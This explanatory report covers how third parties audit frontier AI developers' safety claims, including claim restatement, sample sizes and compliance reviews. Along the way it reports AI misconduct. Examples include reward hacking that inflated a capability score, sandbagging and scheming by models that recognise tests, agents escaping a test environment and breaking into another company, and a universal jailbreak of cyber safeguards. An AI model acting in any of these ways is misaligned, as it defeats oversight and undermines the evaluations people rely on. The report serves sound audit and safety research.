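# Third-party audits of AI developers' safety claims: what auditors check, and against what

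## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a systematic examination of the company by a qualified outsider, who gathers evidence and reports whether the company's statements are accurate, whether its conduct meets applicable standards, or both. The idea mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish a good deal about the safety and security of their products, but outsiders can confirm little of it. Financial accounting has long handled this situation by having an independent firm examine a company's private books and give investors its opinion.

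Third-party auditing of AI developers is new. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published a detailed proposal for it, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026 and wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They did count a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of confidence.

### Verification, evaluation, assessment and audit

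People in the field use these words loosely, but Brundage and colleagues define them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a company's figure for training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, which an auditor checks against the company's records. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. It doesn't require the developer to have claimed anything beforehand. For example, an evaluator might give a model five hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes.

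Assessment covers both activities, whether they are rigorous or casual and whether they use public or private information. An audit is a demanding kind of assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims systematically enough that other people can rely on the result. For a frontier AI audit, the paper also requires that the examiner come from outside the company and have deep and secure access to its unpublished information.

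Some researchers use "audit" more broadly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) include tests of how discriminatory, deceptive or sycophantic an AI system is, and they consider a person who sees only a model's outputs to be an auditor with little access. Under this broader meaning, a company could announce an audit after a university group had queried its chatbot for a week, and a reader who had the narrower meaning in mind would think someone had seen the internal records.

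In the narrower sense, an audit checks whether the company's claims about safety and security are true. It also judges the company's systems and practices against a criterion, meaning a rule or benchmark from the company's own policies, the law or good industry practice. Auditors need the criterion because checking a claim is only as useful as the claim itself. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that says merely that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could easily confirm this, but nobody would learn anything useful. Brundage and colleagues also found that outsiders had so far done much more measuring than confirming, partly because developers' claims about how well their safeguards work were often too vague to confirm.

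### The parties and their documents

Four parties have a stake in an audit. The developer makes the claims and holds most of the evidence, and the auditor examines those claims. Brundage and colleagues favour a division of labour in which private bodies carry out the audits, while the regulator sets minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence and penalises negligent work. The public includes everyone who has to rely on the result without seeing the evidence, such as ordinary users, insurers pricing a policy and government agencies choosing a supplier.

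An auditor usually starts from something the developer has already written, such as its safety framework. This is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three mention outside evaluation but leave the developer room not to use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

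A safety framework sets out a company's commitments about its future conduct. A system card describes one system the company has built, including its properties, its risks and the tests the company ran, and is usually published at release. Brundage and colleagues liken it to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor then examines. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues how much danger its models pose, based on its test results and its description of the safeguards. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An auditor will therefore find most of the claims to check in system cards and risk reports, and the first set of criteria to check them against in the safety framework.

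### How an audit differs from testing

Developers usually test their own models in two steps, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An internal team first assesses what dangerous things the model can do, then assesses the mitigations, the measures meant to stop it from doing them. Internal testers work close to the model and can repair a weakness during training, before any outsider arrives, but they cannot give a second opinion on their own work. The Forum lists confirmation first among the functions of outside assessors, who look at how the developer conducted its tests and so treat those tests as part of the evidence.

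Governments test models as well. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both examined an OpenAI model before its release. Both tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and AISI also tried to break through the safeguards. The longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks, and the deepest access included versions of the model with the safety filters switched off. Brundage and colleagues note that government testers found problems that developers then fixed before release. The listed topics cover capabilities and safeguards, but not how the company decided to release the model.

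Governments could in principle do the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues advise against relying on them, because agencies struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to keep up with the industry, and because doing so would concentrate power over AI in one institution. These are reasonable points, though several of them work at organisations that already assess AI models privately and would presumably do more of this work if governments didn't do it all.

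People who have no special arrangement with the company also test its models. Academics and customers deciding what to buy do this, and anyone with an account can. Such testing scales easily and needs nobody's permission, but the testers never see a model that the company uses only internally, and they cannot tell whether the company has softened or withheld an unfavourable result. Charnock and colleagues found that even outsiders with a contract typically tested a version of the model through an API, the interface by which other software sends it requests, and had no access to the live systems inside the company.

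All of this testing examines the model or the product around it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company instead, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. In their example, an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but doesn't examine an internal tool with much broader permissions, so readers get the wrong idea of the company even though the finding is true.

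### Why self-assessment and publication fall short

A frontier developer has to decide whether its own model is too risky to release, and it does so while competing on capability, speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe how this competition can lead managers to press safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Close-knit teams can also talk themselves out of their doubts without anyone being dishonest. An outside auditor has no launch date to meet, although an auditor paid by the company has its own conflict of interest.

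Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything and letting readers judge. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is hard to dispute in the case of biological weapons, where a full list of the requests that got past a model's safeguards would help someone trying to build one. But secrecy is also convenient, and Brundage and colleagues think that legitimate reasons explain far less than all of the current gaps in reporting.

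Another weakness of publication is that interpreting the numbers takes expertise. One such number is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a research paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model can decline a question at first and answer it later, after the user has gradually changed the context. If two companies published the same refusal rate, one from single questions and the other from long, devious conversations, a lay reader couldn't tell that the second result was far more impressive.

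### From verifiable claims to frontier AI auditing

The current proposals go back to a workshop in April 2019 and the report that came out of it a year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but none of these were binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed that developers make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. An outsider should be able to show that such a claim is probably true or probably false, without needing mathematical proof. The report drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions behind aviation safety rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

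The report described ten mechanisms for supporting such claims, from secure hardware to rewards for people who find flaws. Third-party auditing came first on the list, but the report recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to study how to conduct and pay for audits. OpenAI, where some of the lead authors worked, said at the time that it would look to adopt several of the ten. The report covered both jobs of an audit. It described auditors assessing whether claims were accurate, and it defined auditing as a check of an organisation's behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. It also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

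*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) made the role of secrecy more explicit. It describes an auditor who gains access to restricted information and then either testifies that the developer's claims are true or releases the information in anonymised or aggregated form. By January 2026 Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report, had left OpenAI and co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage traces the new proposal back to the 2020 report and argues that companies should not check their own work on safety, whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. The 2020 report covered self-driving cars, medical systems and search engines, whereas the 2026 proposal deals only with the few companies at the frontier, in much more detail.

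In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessments, in which outsiders work with access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint.

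One of the four agreements comes close to the kind of audit the 2020 paper described. Under it, Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety risks, will assess four stated claims. One is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

### The risks an audit should cover

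Brundage and colleagues name four categories of risk, in each of which harm can follow directly from what the company did or failed to do. In intentional misuse, malicious people use a system, for instance to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Unintended system behaviour ranges from an AI agent that permanently deletes critical files to one that pursues its own goals against its operators' wishes. Information security concerns the theft of, or tampering with, customer data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Emergent social phenomena covers harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm.

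In a check against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, the list covered every incident except those that involved no frontier system or did no very significant harm. This suggests that the list misses no common kind of serious harm, though the exceptions are broad and past incidents are a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. The list deliberately excludes slower changes, such as the loss of skills in a society that leaves its analysis to machines.

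Auditors have more complete criteria for some of the four areas than for others. According to the paper, company policies fully cover only information security and partially cover the other three, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out social effects. An auditor examining emotional dependence on a chatbot therefore has fewer criteria to apply than one examining the theft of model weights.

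### A statement to audit

Suppose that a frontier developer publishes the following in a system card. The company and the statement are hypothetical.

> "Before release we tested the final model's safeguards against biological misuse; they refused at least 99% of the harmful requests, and our safety committee approved release on that evidence."

The statement falls under intentional misuse and is more specific than much of what developers publish. It contains several claims in one sentence, and auditors ask different questions about them for each of the audit's two jobs.

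| Part of the statement | Checking the claim | Judging against criteria |
|---|---|---|
| "Before release we tested the final model's safeguards" | Did the test come before release, and was the tested model the one that customers received? | Did the company's policy, the law or good practice call for this test, or for a different one? |
| "they refused at least 99% of the harmful requests" | Do the records show this figure, and what did the testers count as a request and as a refusal? | Was the test hard enough, and is 99% good enough for a danger of this kind? |
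| "our safety committee approved release on that evidence" | Did the committee see these results and approve the release before it happened? | Did the committee have the authority to refuse, and should this evidence have satisfied it? |

The answers in the two columns can differ. The company may have reported its 99% truthfully, but from a test so easy that the figure means little. It may also have got the figure wrong even though the model's safeguards were adequate.

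## Verifying the claims a company makes

An auditor checking the hypothetical company's statement about biological misuse should establish what the statement means before testing the model. "They refused at least 99% of the harmful requests" could describe the outcome of one test on one day, or it could mean that the released model refuses 99% of the harmful biological requests customers send it. A worried reader will probably take it to mean that someone trying to build a weapon would get no useful help, which is a far stronger claim and needs quite different evidence.

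### From a sentence to a verdict

The auditor first collects the company's claims from its system cards, risk reports, safety framework and public statements. The company can help, but it shouldn't make the final decision about which claims to include, since it has a reason to leave out the ones it doubts.

Next, the auditor restates each claim so that evidence could refute it. Suppose the company's records show a test of 1,000 requests. The narrowest restatement of the 99% claim is that the version of the model customers later received declined at least 990 of those requests before the release date, under scoring rules the company wrote beforehand. If the log shows 985 refusals, the claim is false. A sentence such as "we take biological risk extremely seriously" can't be restated this way, because no record could contradict it. The auditor should report that rather than accept the sentence.

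The auditor then lists what else must be true for the claim to hold. For the 99% figure to apply to customers, the test requests must resemble theirs. The scorer, often another AI model, must detect refusals that still give part of the answer. The company must not have changed the safeguards since the test, and the model must behave the same way in the test as in ordinary use. The auditor can check each of these assumptions or report it as unchecked.

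For each restated claim, the auditor picks evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. A safety team's memo repeating the 99% figure is poor evidence, because the team would have written the same memo after a counting error. The raw test log is much better evidence. Writing down what would refute the claim before looking at the results also helps, since an unfavorable result is easy to explain away afterwards.

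After testing, the auditor concludes that the claim is supported, refuted or not determinable. A claim is supported if the tests would probably have exposed it as false but did not. One solid counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, while refuting a claim about a rate requires counting more cases. "Not determinable" is the right verdict when the logs no longer exist, the company withheld them, or the available test was too weak. The auditor and the company may both want to avoid this verdict because it looks like a failed audit, but readers still learn something from it, for instance that the company made a public statement without keeping the records to back it up.

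Auditors' exact wording matters. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. In July 2026 it reported that it "did not find evidence" of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. A headline such as "Apollo finds GPT-5.6 safe" would misstate this result, which covers only what Apollo found in its tests and how the model compares with others.

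### Claims too vague to check

Auditors cannot restate many published claims precisely enough to check them. Leading companies publish results from dangerous-capability tests and base important statements about risk on them, but no widely used standard governs how they document those tests, and the details vary widely between model reports. A report may give the score without the number of attempts, or name the test without the version of the model.

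The details of a test can change its result. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several examples, many of which involve the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a chance to retry. In one exercise, the UK's AISI had models attack a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. If a company reports that its model "could not complete the attack" without stating the budget, and a critic reports the opposite, both could be telling the truth because they may have used different budgets.

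OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test supports, what the tasks were like, and exactly which model, tools and safeguards the evaluators tested. It also wants them to give the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and the checks for misleading results. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI recommends calling it a lower bound. This is good advice that would make most system cards easier to audit, but it has an exception for "any security or confidentiality concerns", which a reluctant company could interpret broadly. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own agent software. This makes sense because its customers use Codex, but it means the company under test supplies part of the test setup.

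The Canadian AI Safety Institute also addresses this problem in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The institute notes that developers, outside evaluators, agencies and independent researchers disclose different things because their interests differ, and it proposes reporting principles for all of them. Until developers adopt such principles, auditors have to get the missing details from internal records, and nobody else has access to those details.

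The hypothetical system card has this problem too. It doesn't give the number of requests or explain who wrote them.

### What evidence each kind of claim needs

Developers make claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, how secure the company is, how the company makes decisions, and what has happened in the past. An auditor who checks one type of claim with evidence suited to another can easily become confident in a wrong answer.

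| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that could refute it | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "The model cannot carry out a long cyberattack" | Tests with good tools and a generous budget | Mistaking a weak test setup for a weak model |
| Safeguard | "The safeguards prevent biological misuse" | Determined attacks on the version that customers get | Letting ordinary requests stand in for an attacker |
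| Security | "Only twelve people can copy the model weights" | Account permissions, access logs, an attempted break-in | Accepting the written policy as proof of practice |
| Process | "The committee saw the results and approved release" | Dated minutes, the papers members received, interviews | Relying on records that someone wrote afterwards |
| Past conduct | "No model tried to evade monitoring last year" | Complete logs and a detector of known accuracy | Forgetting the systems that nobody monitored |

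Capability scores can be too high or too low. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 first appeared to have a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A score can also be too high because the answers were in the training data. It can be too low if the model refuses to attempt the tasks, or if a task is impossible because a file is missing.

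An auditor of safety claims should worry more about test errors that lower a model's score than about errors that raise it. A company that says its model is too weak to be dangerous benefits from a low score, so its staff have little reason to look for faults, such as missing files, that make the model seem less capable. Errors that raise the score matter more when a company wants to show how capable its model is.

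To verify a claim about safeguards, a tester has to match the attacker the claim describes. AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. It produced forbidden content on the malicious queries OpenAI supplied, including in long conversations where the model acted as an agent. The experts used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn. OpenAI accepts that a test without this kind of effort would support only a narrower claim about simple prompting. It adds, reasonably, that a tester with an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate the danger.

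Testing a model cannot verify claims about a company's processes or past conduct, such as whether a committee met. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that it is also not enough to verify claims about safety in use. Influential benchmarks score a model's outputs on fixed inputs, whereas a deployed model has users, tools and a company's controls around it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, considers it very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. In the same article, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel notes that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds more sources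 of variation each time. Claims about agents, which companies increasingly sell, are therefore harder to verify than similar claims about chatbots.

### Confirming the company's test or running a different one

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from examining the same claim by other methods. Confirmation starts from the developer's work, as in replication, where assessors rerun important tests with the same prompts and scoring. They usually concentrate on results that were surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, and they need a nearly identical model and the full original instructions. Replication can expose programming errors or scores that change with slight rewording of the prompt. It is expensive, and two runs of the same test will differ a little because models' outputs vary.

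Assessors can also review a test's methodology without running anything, to check whether the test measures what the company thinks it measures. For example, a model might do well on questions about pathogens because it knows a lot of microbiology, even if it couldn't help someone make a weapon. This kind of review won't catch a bug that appears only when the test runs. In a holistic review, assessors follow the company's whole argument from the test results to the decision. The Forum lists common flaws in such arguments, including treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence and underestimating attackers. But reviewers who only read documents may never learn that what the company built differs from what it intended to build.

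A company's safety claim can depend on assumptions as well as test results, as Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming shows. A safety case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The company's researchers tested several frontier models, which passed two of five tests of stealth and three of eleven tests of situational awareness (what a model knows about itself and its circumstances). The researchers concluded that current models posed no severe risk from scheming. That conclusion depends on their expectation that a model would pass most of the tests before it became capable of scheming. Rerunning the tests could confirm the scores but would not support that expectation.

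A team that reviewed the safety case challenged the argument as well as the numbers. It checked the logic and the scope, built its own representation of the system, and identified four ways harm could occur. Some members weighed the evidence while others searched for counterclaims. The team also brainstormed alternative explanations and developed the three most promising into full arguments against the original conclusion. This last step is worth copying because someone who reads a well-organised argument from beginning to end tends to accept its framing, and writing the opposing case makes that harder.

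With other methods, assessors choose the tests themselves. In open-ended assessment, they bring their own tasks and measurements, as METR does for autonomous research and Apollo Research does for scheming. In adversarial testing, they try to defeat the safeguards with the techniques a malicious person would use. Getting the same result from two different methods is stronger evidence than getting it from the same test run twice, because a mistake in the first test's design doesn't carry over to the second.

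The two approaches can refute different claims. If the auditor reruns the hypothetical company's 1,000 requests and gets 940 refusals, something is wrong with the reported result. If the auditor instead writes 1,000 new and more devious requests and gets 940 refusals, the company may have reported its own test accurately, but the new result counts against the broader claim that the safeguards refuse 99% of harmful requests. An audit report that confused the two could accuse an honest company of lying, or let a company defend a misleading claim by showing that it had reported its own test correctly.

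The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. This would save effort, but the judgement that a model is far from the threshold usually rests on the developer's own tests. If those tests were too weak, the auditor would skip the work that could have revealed the problem. The Forum's members are the companies that outsiders would assess. Its version of open-ended assessment can include developer staff who are sufficiently independent of the testing team, though they aren't third parties.

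### What a run of clean trials supports

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the 99% figure holds for customers. The auditor draws 299 requests at random from a pool that fairly represents the harmful biological requests customers send, and the model refuses every one. If the model really failed 1% of the time, the probability of this clean run would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times:

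0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

If a model had a failure rate of 1%, the probability that it would pass 299 independent trials without a failure would be just under 5%, and for any higher failure rate it would be smaller. A clean run of 299 trials therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%. The test uses 299 trials because with 298 the probability would be just over 5%. The 95% describes the method, which would pass a model with a failure rate of 1% or more at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%.

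As a rule of thumb, the number of trials an auditor needs, if none fail, is about three divided by the claimed failure rate. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, supporting a rate below 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

If a company's model refused 990 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the company could truthfully report 99% for that test. But at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.7%. To support a claim of "at least 99%" for customers in general, the model could have failed no more than four times in the thousand. The trials also have to be independent. If someone wrote ten questions and had a computer reword each of them a hundred times, the company would have far less evidence than 1,000 independent questions would provide.

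Random sampling can miss failures that an attacker would find by searching. Suppose one strange phrasing in a million always gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 299, or even 2,995, will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds it can use it for every question and post it online for others. The universal jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5 was a failure of this sort, and the experts found it by looking for it.

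Even an attacker with no such trick can keep asking. If each request has an independent 1% chance of success, the same calculation gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one answer in 299 requests. Sending that many requests might attract attention, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Still, a 99% refusal rate isn't enough for a company to claim that its safeguards are secure against a patient attacker.

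### How much a clean audit should reassure

An auditor can miss a flaw for many reasons besides a small sample. How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how likely the flaw was before the audit and how likely the audit was to catch it if it existed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence, combines the two.

Take a flaw with a prior probability of 10%, meaning that people who knew the industry well would have expected it in one company out of ten. Assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 companies, 100 then have the flaw. If the audit catches it 80% of the time, it finds 80 of them and misses 20. The 900 sound companies also get clean reports, so 20 of the 920 companies with clean reports have the flaw, or about 2%. If the audit catches it only 30% of the time, it misses 70 companies out of 970 with clean reports, or about 7%.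 In symbols, where d is the probability that the audit catches an existing flaw:

P(flaw, given a clean audit) = 0.10 × (1 − d) / [0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.90]

The weaker audit lowers the probability of the flaw only from 10% to 7%, but its report might look exactly like the stronger audit's. Both would list the tests and include the sentence "we found no evidence of the flaw". An audit report is therefore hard to use without some estimate of d, the probability that the audit would find the flaw if it existed. The auditor can roughly estimate d by planting known flaws and counting how many the procedure finds. The planted flaws should be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody has seen the real ones.

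The result also depends on the starting figure. A sceptic who began at 50% would still be at about 17% after a clean result from the stronger audit, and at 41% after one from the weaker audit. Two sensible people can therefore read the same clean report and disagree about whether the company should release its model.

Audits sometimes raise false alarms. If an audit correctly accused 80 flawed companies but also wrongly accused 10% of 900 sound ones, 90 of its 170 accusations would be mistaken, which is slightly more than half. Auditors should therefore recheck an alarming result before they publish it, and give the company a chance to point out an error.

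### Models that recognise a test

Unlike most software, a frontier model may work out from the wording of a task, or the files around it, that it is being tested, and then behave differently. Developers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both evaluation awareness and deception could look harmless in testing and act otherwise once in use. One form of this is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

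This directly affects d. Suppose a set of tests would catch a harmful tendency 80% of the time in a model that didn't recognise them as tests. If a model with that tendency had a five-in-eight chance of recognising the whole set as a test and behaving well, the tests would catch it only 30% of the time. A clean result would then leave the probability of the flaw at 7% instead of 2%, and auditors couldn't tell from the scores which figure applied.

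Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 shows how hard such results are to interpret. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model reasons to believe that a high score might lead the company to block its release or train away some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 behaved well anyway, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a related task. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the written record of its intermediate steps, and in 52% of the samples found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. It found no such signs in the comparison samples.

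The result was still useful, because the other 48% of the samples showed no sign that the model had recognised the test, and a strong tendency to sandbag would probably have appeared in some of them. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its output. If recognition were most common where the model had something to hide, the remaining samples would be much less informative than their number suggests.

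Better test design can make some tests harder for models to recognize. After UK AISI rebuilt its test environment to resemble real use, models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks run inside it from real ones. They could still tell alignment tests from harmless real use, because the tasks themselves were recognizable as tests. However, AISI had explicitly asked the models to make this distinction, and models that can identify a test when asked may not suspect one otherwise.

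Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of this recognition rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers suppress the recognition and decreases when they add it. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo describe a training method that cut covert actions about thirtyfold. Some of that fall may have come from models getting better at noticing tests, so an auditor checking a claim of "thirty times less scheming" would have to separate this effect from a real reduction in scheming.

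Auditors can also mistakenly conclude that a model is scheming. Researchers at AISI have criticised many scheming tests for lacking a clear hypothesis and a control condition, meaning a comparison run without the supposed cause. Without a control, a model that follows a confusing instruction can look like a model with a secret plan. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that the criticism fails to distinguish more careful studies from the rest. He may well be right about his own work, but an auditor should still ask for the control condition every time, because a developer will ask for it when the finding is unwelcome.

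Models can recognise that they are being tested, and Apollo Research thinks the remedy is deeper access for auditors, including to a model's internal computations. Researchers could then look for this recognition even when the model doesn't state it, and could suppress it during a test to see what changes. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the request follows fairly directly from the problem. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can't check whether the model gave them because it recognised the test.

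### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Another remedy is to depend less on tests. Apollo Research has set out a way to do this in a series of proposals and will try it at OpenAI under the November 2026 agreement. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes that assessors verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report the results publicly. The proposal covers only scheming and the loss of control that could follow from it. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and borrows many of them from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

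A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) named four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempt to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's list, which thezvi reproduces, has the same four claims in slightly different words.

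| Subject | Apollo Research's version | OpenAI's version | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training did not reward subversion | The same | Training data, reward signals, earlier versions of the model |
| Testing | Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Test results, including deliberate attacks |
| Internal use | No model ever attempted subversion | The same, without the "ever" | Activity logs and behaviour that monitors flagged |
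| Detection | Subversive reasoning "would be detected" | It "would be detectable" | Trials of the monitors on known examples |

The differences in wording change what an auditor would have to show. Apollo's claim about testing concerns the model's tendencies, while OpenAI's concerns only what happened in the tests, so a model that recognised every test and behaved well in them would satisfy OpenAI's version. Likewise, a claim that reasoning is detectable can be true even if no one at the company is looking for it. Apollo's staff may well examine the stronger versions anyway, but if their final report says only that OpenAI's four claims are supported, that finding won't cover the stronger versions.

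Checking the claim about training requires evidence that outside testers have rarely had. A model may learn to deceive because deception earned it a high score at some point in training, and the finished version may no longer show this openly. Apollo Research therefore wants assessors to examine versions saved during training, the tasks the model practised on, the rewards it received, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

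The break-in also shows why the claim about internal use needs to be restated carefully. Whether the agents' escape refutes "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" depends on whether a test counts as internal use, whether an escape counts as subversion, and which models and months the claim covers. If the company and the assessor settle those definitions after seeing the logs, they could choose ones that make the claim true.

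The four claims also depend on one another. Finding no subversion in the activity logs is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected it, so the claim about internal use is no stronger than the claim about detection. If the monitors catch 30% of attempts, a search that finds nothing is about as reliable as the weaker audit in the earlier calculation. An assessor could measure the catch rate by giving the monitors invented examples of subversive reasoning, some of them subtle, and counting how many they flag. The claim about testing has a different weakness, because a model that recognizes a test might behave differently during it. Training records avoid this problem, since the model can't change how it behaved six months earlier. Evidence from several sources is therefore more useful than another thousand test questions.

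thezvi reports that six people from Apollo will work on this for four months, in two stages. They will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims, including the questions they couldn't assess. Their access has limits, and according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. Four months is not long to examine how a frontier model was trained, so "not determinable" may turn out to be a common verdict.

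A claim-based audit also checks only the claims on its list, a weakness that more time wouldn't fix. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will instead look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. This search can find problems that nobody had thought to make a claim about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, gives a similar reason for interviewing employees: "They tell you what you're missing."

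## Checking conduct against the company's own safety policy

A frontier developer can publish a true statement about its safety testing and still have broken its own rules, for example by running an easier test than it had promised. To check for this, an outsider has to compare what the company did with what its safety framework required. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. When they wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews, but nobody seemed to have published practical guidance on how to do one.

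Some researchers prefer "review" to "audit" because companies impose these frameworks on themselves, and because an audit is usually more formal and gives more assurance. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework but not whether the framework is any good, so a company could pass by following a weak policy.

### How a compliance review works

Planning a review involves six decisions. For each, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, and companies can mix the three.

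| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| What they examine | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical sources |
| How they judge compliance | By the framework as written | By a short list of controls | By a full list of controls |
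| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A public summary, with private details for key stakeholders |
| What happens after a failure | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It does so for a broader set of key areas |
| When | On no fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

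The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) routinely review compliance and handle confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but firms of their kind had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues compared the candidates. The paper therefore pairs the two types of firm, although a joint review costs more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

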